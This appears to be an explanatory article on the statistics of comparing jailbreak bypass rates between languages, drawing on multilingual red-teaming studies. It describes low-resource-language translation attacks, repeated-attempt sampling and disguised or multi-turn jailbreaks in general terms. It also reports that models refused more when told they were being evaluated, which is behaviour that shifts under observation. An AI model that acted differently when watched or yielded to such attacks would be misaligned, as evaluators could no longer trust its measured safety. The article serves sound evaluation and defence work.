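# How much evidence small jailbreak samples give about differences in bypass rates between languages

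## Bypass rates and how they are compared between languages

Companies that release AI language models train them to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Since 2023, researchers have reported that these refusals fail more often in some languages than in others. They often express the gap as a multiple, such as a model being "three times as likely" to give harmful help in one language as in another. The same multiple can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. If a researcher gives a model 50 harmful requests in each of two languages and gets harmful help twice in the first and six times in the second, the model failed three times as often in the second language in that sample. The multiple would be the same with 200 and 600 failures in 5,000 requests each.

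Two failures in the first language and six in the second are weak evidence that the model's refusals would work less well in the second language on other requests. If refusals worked equally well in both, eight failures would still split six to two, or more unevenly, about 29% of the time, just as eight tosses of a fair coin would. The threefold ratio also depends heavily on single failures. Moving one failure from the second language to the first would reduce the ratio to 1.7 (3 against 5), and moving one the other way would raise it to seven (1 against 7). The true gap may be threefold or larger, but eight failures are too few to tell.

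Epidemiologists, who study which people fall ill and why, have long experience of comparing groups with only a handful of cases in each. Their simplest table and much of their vocabulary apply to AI models almost unchanged.

### Prompts, safeguards, bypasses and judges

A safeguard is anything the developer has put in place to stop a model from giving harmful help, usually training to refuse and sometimes also a separate filter that screens prompts (the text users send) or answers. A bypass is a response that gives harmful help the safeguards should have prevented, and the bypass rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a bypass. Papers use several names for this rate. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls it the jailbreak success rate, and "attack success rate" is just as common. Both names suggest an attacker, but a bypass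 also occurs when someone asks a dangerous question in their own language, without trying to trick the model, and gets a dangerous answer.

A judge, which can be a person or a model, labels each response as a bypass or not. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 score responses from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal) and treated scores from 1 to 3 as unsafe. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, labelled responses by hand and kept a third category for answers that were nonsensical or unrelated to the request. That category matters most in languages that a model handles badly. A garbled answer gives no harmful help, so it normally counts as "no bypass" and lowers the bypass rate, even though no safeguard blocked the request.

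The languages suspected of having higher bypass rates are mostly low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text available for training models. Developers rarely publish how much text in each language they used to train a model, so researchers instead use the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, called a language high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) sorts 23 languages by the same cut-offs.

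The low-resource label has little to do with how many people speak a language. Bengali is low-resource by this rule and has some 285 million native speakers. The label also covers languages with very different shares. Of the four African languages that Marx and Dunaiski tested, Afrikaans has a share of 0.0095% and isiXhosa 0.0007%, a thirteenfold difference. An average over "low-resource languages" therefore depends a good deal on which ones a researcher picks.

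### The two-by-two table

To compare two groups, epidemiologists start with a table of two rows and two columns. The rows hold the exposure, which is whatever distinguishes the groups, and the columns hold the outcome. *Measures of Association*, a chapter from an epidemiology training text, applies the term "exposure" to contaminated food and toxic waste but also to age, sex, occupation and living conditions. In one of its examples, a 1999 tuberculosis outbreak in a South Carolina prison, the exposure is the dormitory wing and the outcome is tuberculosis. The disease developed in 28 of 157 inmates in the east wing and 4 of 137 in the west wing.

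For an AI model, the language of the prompt takes the place of the wing, and each bypass takes the place of a case of disease. With 2 and 6 bypasses in 50 requests each, and with the letters that epidemiologists give to the four cells, the table is:

| | Bypass | No bypass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language | 6 (a) | 44 (b) | 50 |
| First language | 2 (c) | 48 (d) | 50 |

The bypass rate is 2/50 (4%) in the first language and 6/50 (12%) in the second. There are three usual ways to compare them.

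| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) | 12% − 4% = 8 percentage points |
| Rate ratio | a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) | 12% ÷ 4% = 3 |
| Odds ratio | (a × d) ÷ (b × c) | (6 × 48) ÷ (44 × 2) = 3.3 |

Epidemiologists would call the second measure a risk ratio, since they prefer to reserve "rate" for events counted over a period of time. People who test AI models use "rate" for a proportion.

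The odds of a bypass are the number of requests that produced one divided by the number that did not. They are 6 to 44 in the second language and 2 to 48 in the first. When bypasses are rare, nearly all requests produce none, so the odds are almost the same as the rate and the odds ratio is close to the rate ratio. *Measures of Association* gives an example with risks of 5% and 1%, where the risk ratio is 5.0 and the odds ratio is 5.2. The two ratios differ much more when bypasses are common. Rates of 60% and 20% give a rate ratio of 3 but an odds ratio of 6, and it would be a serious mistake to read that 6 as "six times as likely". Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that this mistake is quite common in published studies. Odds ratios are still reported because logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces them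 automatically.

The choice between the rate ratio and the rate difference matters because they measure different things. A rise from 4% to 12% and a rise from 0.04% to 0.12% are both threefold, but the first means 8 extra bypasses in every 100 harmful requests and the second means fewer than one in every 1,000. Oregon State University's *Introduction to 2 x 2 Tables, Epidemiologic Study Design* cautions for this reason that ratios can mislead when the underlying risks are small. The difference can mislead too, because a rise of 2 percentage points could be from 58% to 60%, which hardly matters, or from 1% to 3%, which triples the rate. Reporting both rates with the counts behind them lets the reader calculate either measure.

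The rate ratio cannot be calculated when the comparison language has no bypasses, because that would mean dividing by zero, but the rate difference still can. The ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. In the example, the model avoided a bypass in 88% of requests in the second language and 96% in the first, a ratio of 0.92. From the same 100 answers, the model can correctly be described as "three times as likely to fail" or "8% less likely to stay safe" in the second language. Cochrane's rule of thumb is to count the less common outcome, which for a model with working safeguards is the bypass.

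"Three times as likely" is the safe wording for a risk ratio of 3, because sources disagree about phrases like "three times more likely". Cochrane's handbook uses that phrase for a risk ratio of 3, but Oregon State University advises "times as high", saying that "two times higher" strictly means a ratio of 3.

### Where the threefold claim comes from

Deng and colleagues published the threefold figure in October 2023. In a trial run, they machine translated 15 harmful English prompts into 30 languages and gave them to ChatGPT. The average bypass rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. For the main study, they added 300 prompts from a collection that the AI company Anthropic had gathered by having people try to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated all 315 prompts into Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource), Arabic, Korean and Thai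 (medium-resource), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource). The researchers gave the prompts to two OpenAI models, ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, machine translated the answers into English, and used GPT-4 to judge them.

ChatGPT's bypass rate was 4.34% in the three high-resource languages and 14.92% in the three low-resource ones, a ratio of 3.4. GPT-4's rates were 3.60% and 10.16%, a ratio of 2.8. For both models, the rate was therefore about three times as high in the low-resource languages.

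This was a large study for the field, with 945 answers from each model at each resource level, but the averages cover a lot of variation between languages. For ChatGPT, the percentages in the low-resource group correspond to 89 bypasses in Bengali, 25 in Swahili and 27 in Javanese. Vietnamese, a high-resource language, also had 25, and Thai, in the middle group, had 57. Without Bengali, the ratio between the low-resource and high-resource groups falls from 3.4 to 1.9. GPT-4's bypasses were spread more evenly across the three low-resource languages, at 40, 20 and 36 in the same order, so the pattern of more bypasses in low-resource languages does not depend on Bengali alone. Still, the claim that bypasses are three times as likely in low-resource languages describes the average of three particular languages, and for ChatGPT it doesn't fit any of them well.

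The claim also applies only to plain requests. The gap disappeared when Deng and colleagues added an English instruction designed to defeat the safeguards. ChatGPT's rate was then 81.90% in the high-resource languages and 79.37% in the low-resource ones.

The 2023 multiple is best read as a historical measurement of two models that have long since been replaced, but it is still quoted. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026), a paper on automated moderation, gives it as "about three times as likely" in its review of the evidence, without naming the two models. Results on later models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues ran the same set of prompts on 61 model configurations, 22 of which failed most often in English. Marx and Dunaiski had 47 of the English prompts machine translated into their four African languages and tried them on seven models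 newer than the 2023 pair. Bypass rates were mostly low, and language had no statistically significant effect within any single model, though with 47 prompts per language only a large effect would have been easy to detect. By contrast, Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, found mean bypass rates in translation of 21.9% to 44.4% across ten models and 78 low-resource languages, using only requests that a model had handled safely in English.

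### A small study in six languages

Many comparisons between languages are much smaller than Deng and colleagues' study. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, September 2026) is a useful example because its design is simple and its counts are easy to recover. Gaikwad argues that safety tests written in English overlook harms that arise in other languages, and supports this with an experiment that can be run on a laptop in about two hours.

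Gaikwad drew 100 random requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. The sample kept the proportions of HarmBench's three parts, with 50 standard requests, 25 contextual requests, which come with background text, and 25 requests for copyrighted material. Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. The translation program NLLB-200 translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a second small Meta model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, judged the responses.

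Gaikwad then left the copyright requests out of the results. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on demand but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so that part of the test measured ability rather than safety. This left 75 requests in each language. Gaikwad prints percentages for the two remaining parts, and they correspond to these numbers of bypasses:

| Language | Standard (of 50) | Contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) | Bypass rate |
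|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9.3% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6.7% |

These rates are far below the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach had reported for GPT-4 in low-resource languages in 2023.

Gaikwad calls the experiment "an existence proof". An existence proof shows that something happens, and one genuine bypass is enough for that. It doesn't show how much more often bypasses happen in Swahili than in English, or why. Gaikwad says the experiment cannot separate the effect of the language from bad translation or mistakes by the judge. For instance, no Yoruba speaker had checked the six contextual responses that the judge marked unsafe in that language. Gaikwad also advises against relying on any single percentage, because the ranges of uncertainty are so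 wide.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

Those ranges are confidence intervals, computed by a method designed so that, if a study were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. None of the 50 standard requests in English led to a bypass. Gaikwad's 95% interval for them runs from 0% to 7.1%, so this result is compatible with a true bypass rate of several per cent.

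Coverage is the share of a method's intervals that contain the true value. Researchers can check it by simulating data from a known value thousands of times. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reports a check in which 95.0% of 30,000 nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. In another check, in *Transmission of human handedness*, fewer than 20% of 15,000 such intervals did.

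## Stating which two rates are being compared

A researcher has to define the true bypass rate before anyone can check whether an interval contains it. Statisticians call the exact quantity being estimated the estimand. For a bypass rate, four choices define it: which harmful requests are included, how many attempts each one gets, which model settings are used, and what counts as success. In Gaikwad's six-language experiment, the estimand for Swahili is roughly the share of requests like HarmBench's standard and contextual ones that, when translated by one particular program and put once to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would get an answer that Llama-Guard-3-1B marks unsafe. A different translator, a second attempt or a stricter judge would each change the true rate, and testing more prompts would not undo that change.

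Temperature, one of the settings that are easy to overlook, controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each word. At zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and at higher temperatures its answers vary. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3 and found higher bypass rates at the higher temperatures within each family of models. A researcher who tested English at one temperature and Swahili at another could therefore find a gap caused by temperature rather than language.

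### Two conditions for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare bypass rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that the observed rates measure those estimands accurately. A comparison can fail the second condition because some "harmful" prompts are harmless, or because the judge makes more mistakes in one language than in the other.

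A clinical trial illustrates the first condition. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. These rates can be compared because both measure survival over the same period. If the 65% referred to survival after two years instead, no doctor would accept the comparison, since more patients are alive after two years than after three whatever the treatment. Enrolling more patients would narrow the confidence intervals around the two rates but wouldn't make them comparable.

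Medical researchers would be unlikely to make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found close equivalents in well-known papers on jailbreaking. In one, researchers reported a bypass rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. The rival method produced one answer per request, while the new method produced 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

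### One attempt or several

A bypass rate is usually a share of requests, so a researcher who makes several attempts at each request needs a rule for combining the results. A common rule counts the request as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Four attempts at 10% each give 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

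The effect on a comparison between languages is easiest to see with single-attempt rates of 4% and 12%:

| Attempts per request, in both languages | First language | Second language | Rate difference (percentage points) | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 15.1% | 40.0% | 25.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 33.5% | 72.1% | 38.6 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 87.0% | 99.8% | 12.8 | 1.1 |

Every row describes the same model with the same safeguards. Within a row, both languages get the same number of attempts, so their rates can be compared. That number differs between rows, and "three times as likely" is true only of the first. Comparing rates from different rows is a mistake because one attempt in the first language and four in the second give rates of 4% and 40%, which makes the threefold gap look tenfold.

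The table assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Real requests differ, so the formula cannot be applied to an average rate. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the single-attempt rate is 20%, and the share that succeed at least once stays at 20% however many attempts the researcher makes. If instead each of the 100 requests succeeds one time in five, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but after 49 attempts almost every request will have succeeded at least once.

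Chouldechova and colleagues observed this difference in an experiment with two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. They put 100 harmful requests to each model and collected 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings. The single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% in nearly all settings, changing only at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but more of them went from almost no chance to a small one. Over 49 attempts, a small chance per attempt makes at least one success probable. The researchers also put 160 plain requests to the 7B model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with about as many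 attempts, though with a different judge.

Languages may also differ in how consistently a model answers the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave each model each prompt ten times and found that answers were most consistent in English. In low-resource languages, more prompts produced a harmful answer on some attempts and a safe one on others. So even if English and a low-resource language had the same single-attempt rate, the any-of-ten rate would tend to be higher in the low-resource language. Whether that counts as a language gap depends on which of the two rates the researcher meant to estimate.

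### The 79% figure for GPT-4

The best-known number in this field, from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), is an any-of-four rate. Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, into 12 languages. They collected one answer to each instruction in each language at temperature zero and labelled it by hand as a bypass, a refusal or unclear. Unclear answers were nonsensical or neither helped nor refused.

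| Language of the instruction | Attempts per instruction | Bypass | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 1 | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 1 | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 1 | 28.8% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 1 | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Any of these four low-resource languages | 4 | 79.0% | | |
| Any of four mid-resource languages | 4 | 21.9% | | |
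| Any of four high-resource languages | 4 | 11.0% | | |

According to the abstract, GPT-4 gave harmful help with the translated instructions 79% of the time. But according to the methods section, an instruction counts towards the 79% if it worked in at least one of the four languages. No single language came close to 79%, and the average of the four was 35%. If outcomes in the four languages had been independent, about 84% of instructions would have worked in at least one. The observed figure is a little lower, probably because some instructions were hard or easy in several languages.

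The 79% rate therefore allows four attempts per request, while the English rate of 1% allows one. The gap is still large when the number of attempts is equal, but its size depends heavily on which rates are compared. On one attempt each, GPT-4 failed 55 times as often in Zulu as in English and 17 times as often in Guarani. On four attempts each, it failed about seven times as often in the low-resource group as in the high-resource group, which consisted of Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi. For the same reason, Gaikwad's rates of 7% to 11% should be compared with Yong and colleagues' 16% to 53% rather than with 79%, although the two studies also used different models and requests.

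Yong and colleagues used the any-of-four rule because someone determined to misuse a model will not give up after one refusal and can pick whichever language works. An any-of-k rate estimates that person's chance of success better than a single-attempt rate does. But the same person can also make several attempts in English, so the fair comparison gives both sides the same k, either by grouping an equal number of languages, as in the last three rows of the table, or by trying several wordings of each request in English. Sending the same English wording four times at temperature zero would add almost nothing, because the model would mostly give the same response.

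Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the number of responses for the same reason. In their tests on the small model Vicuna-7B, one jailbreak method led another by 32 percentage points under the original rules. It trailed by 50 points after they limited each method to five responses per request and simplified the first method's search. The tests used 50 requests and changed two things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of attempts, but they show that a ranking can reverse when the rules change.

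Researchers should choose k based on whose risk they want to describe. A Zulu speaker who asks a dangerous question once, in Zulu, faces the single-attempt rate. The any-of-k rate matters for persistent attackers, and k should be a number of attempts they might plausibly make.

### Keeping only the requests that the model refused in English

Some researchers first put every request to the model in English, discard those that succeed, and translate the rest. This is reasonable, because a request that already works in English can't show what translation adds, but the selection can create a gap in measured bypass rates between two equally safe languages.

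Suppose that each of 100 requests has a 20% chance of success in either language. On the first English attempt, 20 succeed and 80 fail. The researcher keeps only the 80 failures, so English scores 0 out of 80. In translation, 16 of those 80 requests (20%) succeed. The result looks like a rise from 0% to 20%, although language made no difference.

Epidemiologists call this problem regression to the mean. If a clinic selects patients because their blood pressure was high on one visit, their average reading will usually be lower on the next visit even without treatment, because some of them had higher blood pressure than usual on the first. Trials deal with this by including a control group selected in the same way. The equivalent here is a second English attempt at the same 80 requests. In the example, it would also succeed 16 times, so there would be no gap.

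The size of the false gap depends on how much the model's answers to the same request vary. If half the requests have a 40% chance of success and the other half have none, the first English attempt again fails on about 80 requests, but a second would succeed on 12 of them, or 15%. If every request either always succeeds or never does, a second English attempt would succeed on none of the remaining requests, so any increase after translation would be entirely real. A researcher who asks only once in English cannot tell these cases apart.

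Keeping only the prompts that a model refused in English also hides any gap in which English has the higher bypass rate. Zhang and colleagues found that xAI's Grok models failed on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Had they kept only the prompts that Grok refused in English, the English rate would have been zero, so the Bengali rate could not have been lower. The models would have looked weaker in Bengali, even though they failed less often in Bengali on the full set of prompts.

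Migone selected requests in this way for the study of 78 low-resource languages and English, so the average bypass rates show how often translation succeeds where the English response was safe. Measuring how much translation adds would also require knowing how often a second English attempt succeeds on the same requests. Migone calculated the rates under three schemes for conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes. The rankings are therefore poor grounds for calling one model safer than another.

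### Refusals, misunderstandings and unusable answers

The last part of the estimand is the definition of success, which is hardest to apply to answers that are neither harmful nor refusals. In Yong and colleagues' results, GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong instructions, but two-thirds of its answers were unclear. The bypass rate across all instructions was therefore only 29% for Hmong, compared with 53% for Zulu. Leaving out the unclear answers reverses the order, with 86% for Hmong and 76% for Zulu.

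Both calculations are legitimate. The first estimates how often a person who asks in Hmong would get harmful help, and the second estimates how often the safeguards fail when the model clearly complies or clearly refuses. However, the second may compare different requests, because the instructions that GPT-4 answered clearly in Hmong may differ from those it answered clearly in Zulu, and were perhaps simpler.

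A third denominator leaves out refusals. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, uses it alongside the usual bypass rate. A model that refuses 98 of 100 requests and gives harmful help with the other two has a bypass rate of 2%, but 100% of its non-refusals are harmful. The study also records the share of prompts that the model understood, because a bypass rate lower than in English can mean either better safeguards or poor comprehension.

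In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave 296 harmful requests in seven languages to ten models that could fetch a web page before answering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched the page for 39.5% of the English requests, and 73.5% of the answers that followed were harmful. In Lao it fetched the page every time, and 48.5% of the answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers after a fetch was therefore lower in Lao than in English, but the share of all requests that led to a fetch and a harmful answer was higher, at 48.5% compared with about 29% (39.5% of 73.5%).

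Nawal and colleagues also had a model sort the harmless answers into genuine refusals, answers that declined because of the language, unusable answers, and answers that looked harmful after all. Among 200 harmless answers that the four smallest models (3 to 14 billion parameters) had to write in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% declined because of the language or were unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were genuine refusals and 79.2% declined because of the language or were unusable. For the six larger or commercial models, genuine refusals made up at least 70% in every group and language.

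No person checked this sorting, and some of it is debatable. A vague, generic answer might be a failure or a deliberate way of withholding help. If such answers don't count as failures, the 51.5% falls to 34.5%. But a separate test supports the general picture. Nawal and colleagues asked the small models to summarise the goal of each request in English, and the models succeeded for 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in the four lower-resource languages. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, harmful answers in those languages were about as common as in English when the model had understood the request (71.0% against 67.9%) and less common when it had not (53.7% against 63.8%). So the small models' lower rates in those languages are due more to misunderstanding than to better safeguards.

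To distinguish refusal from inability, a researcher can pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, does this for 11 pairs in five languages. In one pair, the harmless request is to pay an authorised invoice and the harmful one is to request a bribe. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 both carried out none of the paired harmful requests. But Gemini completed all 110 of the harmless ones and Claude only 61, so Claude's zero is weaker evidence of refusal. Some models, however, fail harmless requests because they refuse too much, not because they misunderstand. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a bypass rate near zero but also refused many harmless requests in every language.

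The opposite error is to count everything except a refusal as a bypass. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 AdvBench requests on three small models, using the four low-resource languages from Yong and colleagues. They counted a request as successful if it worked in any of the four languages. The success rate was 96.0% when an answer only had to contain no standard refusal phrase, but 2.7% when it also had to be specific and convincing. They read the 50 selected answers for one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

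This choice even determines which language appears less safe. For the original English requests, the two rules gave 12.7% and 8.0%. Under the first rule, the low-resource languages had a far higher bypass rate than English. Under the second, English had the higher rate, even though there were four low-resource languages to choose from. The second result, 4 low-resource bypasses against 12 English ones in 150 combinations of model and request, is weak evidence that English is less safe on these models, but it does not support the huge gap found under the first rule.

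The comparison also needs a rule for empty and invalid answers. Zhang and colleagues treated them as missing data, while Nawal and colleagues scored valid but empty answers as harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that 0.7% of answers were missing or invalid, and at that level the choice hardly matters overall. It could matter a great deal if most of those answers came from one language with only a few bypasses.

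### Plain and disguised requests

Even when the attempts, settings and success rule match, which language has the higher bypass rate can depend on the type of request. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages at temperature zero, using both plain harmful requests and the same requests disguised by published jailbreak methods. With 200 plain requests from HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B had a bypass rate of 6.0% in English and 50.0% in Telugu. With one type of disguise, the rates were 74.0% in English and 40.0% in Telugu. The other three open-weight models (those anyone can download) showed the same reversal. On 520 requests from AdvBench, three of the four open-weight models showed it.

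Comprehension may explain part of the reversal, because disguised requests are harder to understand and Atil and colleagues did not count invalid answers as unsafe. The reversal also does not hold for every disguise. With a second method, GPT-4o's bypass rate was 15.0% in English and 82.0% in Bengali. The length of the exchange matters too. Marx and Dunaiski's translated single requests mostly failed, but their conversations of several turns had bypass rates of 52.7% to 83.6% in English and 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili, depending on the model. A gap measured on plain, single requests therefore does not indicate the size, or even the direction, of the gap on disguised requests or in longer conversations.

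## Choosing the prompts

A bypass rate applies to the requests tested and to any larger set of requests that they fairly represent. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's bypass rate was 53% on FLAMES, a set of Chinese prompts that draws on Chinese values and social norms, but only 3.1% and 1.6% on two sets of simpler Chinese prompts. ChatGPT's bypass rate in Chinese therefore depends on which Chinese requests the researcher has in mind.

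### Sampling from a defined list

If researchers draw prompts at random from a defined list, their results generalise to the rest of the list, with a margin of error they can calculate. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, drew 199 harmful English prompts at random from one part of IndicAlign, a public collection of data for Indian languages. They had Claude Opus translate the prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and used all 199 in all six languages.

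Statistics can't show whether results from a list of prompts also hold for the requests that people really make. Few researchers outside the AI companies can see those requests, so most rely on lists that other researchers or paid testers wrote. A model may recognise such prompts as a test. When Garg and colleagues added a note that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation, refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English, which brought the Indian languages level with English. The note was explicit, so the experiment doesn't show whether test-like wording alone has this effect. If it does, benchmark prompts could hide a gap between languages that exists in ordinary use.

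A random sample of 50 prompts may include very few from some categories of harm, such as fraud or harassment. Researchers can prevent this by stratifying, which means dividing the list into categories and drawing a set number from each. The mix of categories then has to be the same in every language, because it affects the overall bypass rate. In Gaikwad's six-language experiment, the bypass rate in Hindi was 4% on standard requests and 20% on contextual ones. With 50 standard and 25 contextual requests, the overall rate was 9.3%. With 25 standard and 50 contextual requests, the same two rates would have produced an overall rate of 14.7%.

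Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates in a retirement town and a university town, and they solve it by applying one fixed age distribution to both. Bypass rates can be compared in the same way, by applying one fixed set of category weights, chosen before testing, to every language. It is reasonable either to weight each category by its share of the prompt list, which describes the list as it stands, or to weight all categories equally, which treats them as equally important.

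Near-duplicates make a sample look larger than it is. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, researchers at ETH Zurich expanded 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 harmful and harmless prompts in 60 languages, with up to 15 harmful variants of each request per language. Variants of one request share most of their content, so the researchers treated each original request and all prompts derived from it as a single unit when calculating confidence intervals. Variants do help measure how sensitive models are to wording. On requests from a second collection, WildGuardMix, paraphrases had higher bypass rates than the main wording for all seven models compared, by up to 3.7 points. But adding variants does not increase the number of distinct requests tested.

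A program can find near-duplicates by comparing short strings of characters. The same researchers used this method to keep some of their training prompts from overlapping with two benchmarks. They split each prompt into four-character strings and compared it with each benchmark prompt, dropping it if at least half of the distinct strings in the pair appeared in both prompts. This method catches similar wording but not similar meaning, so someone should also read the list. It is best to remove duplicates in English, before translation, so that every language loses the same prompts.

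### Translated, adapted and natively written prompts

An English list leaves the researcher with a choice of how to obtain prompts in the other languages.

| Type of prompt | What stays the same across languages | What can change along with the language |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | The intended request | Errors and unnatural wording, often worse in low-resource languages |
| Professionally translated | The request, including its foreign names and setting | The translator's choices of wording |
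| Locally adapted | The kind of harm and the outline of the request | Names, institutions, level of detail and sometimes severity |
| Natively written | At most the harm category and the instructions to authors | The request itself, its style and how hard it is to refuse |

Translated prompts are useful for testing whether a model responds differently to the same request in another language. To test how well safeguards protect speakers from the requests that arise in their own communities, native prompts are more suitable. With native prompts, though, a higher bypass rate in Yoruba than in English could be due to the language or to the Yoruba writers having thought of harder requests.

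Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of safety and ten of general ability. Eight were fully native, two were entirely translated from English, two were entirely machine-generated, and 25 mixed these sources. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. Eighteen of the safety benchmarks did not account for dialects or for conversations that mix languages. The scores involve a good deal of judgement. When the two researchers independently scored 12 benchmarks on how native their data were, their agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they tightened the definitions afterwards.

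Translation can alter a request before it reaches the model being tested. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe material for one benchmark and changed some of the rest. *LinguaSafe* (2025), a benchmark in 12 languages, reduced the error rate of its Bengali translations from 71% to 12% by having a language model and then people revise the machine translations.

Translation errors seem to have a modest effect on bypass rates on average. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) compares human and machine translations of the same prompts in four languages.

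The difference was under five percentage points in each language and largest in Bengali, where machine translation gave the lower rate. Five points would hardly matter at a bypass rate of 60%, but would be half the rate at 10%. Zhang and colleagues found only weak correlations, of about 0.1 to 0.2, between the quality of a prompt's translation and the safety of the answers. But the worst translations had an average gap from English of 0.58 on the study's scale, compared with 0.13 for good translations.

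### What local adaptation does to bypass rates

Some researchers go further and replace foreign names and settings with local ones. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, compared three sets of prompts in English and seven African languages. One was a faithful translation of 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public English collection. For another, native speakers adapted the same 100 prompts to African settings before translation. The last contained 343 new prompts by authors in Nigeria. The results for three models in English and Yoruba show how much the choice matters:

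| Prompts | GPT-4o: English / Yoruba | DeepSeek-3.2: English / Yoruba | Claude Opus 4.8: English / Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated (100) | 3.0% / 20.0% | 0.0% / 30.0% | 2.0% / 7.0% |
| Adapted (100) | 23.0% / 40.0% | 12.0% / 29.0% | 11.0% / 9.0% |
| Locally authored (343) | 23.6% / 31.8% | 22.2% / 15.2% | 19.8% / 10.5% |

GPT-4o was nearly seven times as likely to give harmful help in Yoruba as in English on the translated prompts, but only 1.3 times as likely on the locally written ones. For DeepSeek and Claude, the gap between languages changed direction from one prompt set to the other. DeepSeek's lower Yoruba rate on the local prompts may reflect poor comprehension, since about a third of its Yoruba answers neither helped nor refused. Claude gave such answers about equally often in both languages.

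Akinode and colleagues conclude that culturally grounded prompts expose more failures. Their adapted prompts did, but adaptation raised GPT-4o's bypass rate by 20 points in both English and Yoruba, so it didn't widen the gap between the two languages. The increase is also hard to attribute to the African setting alone, because the adapted prompts were more detailed than the originals. In addition, the original English prompts had been public for about two years, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them.

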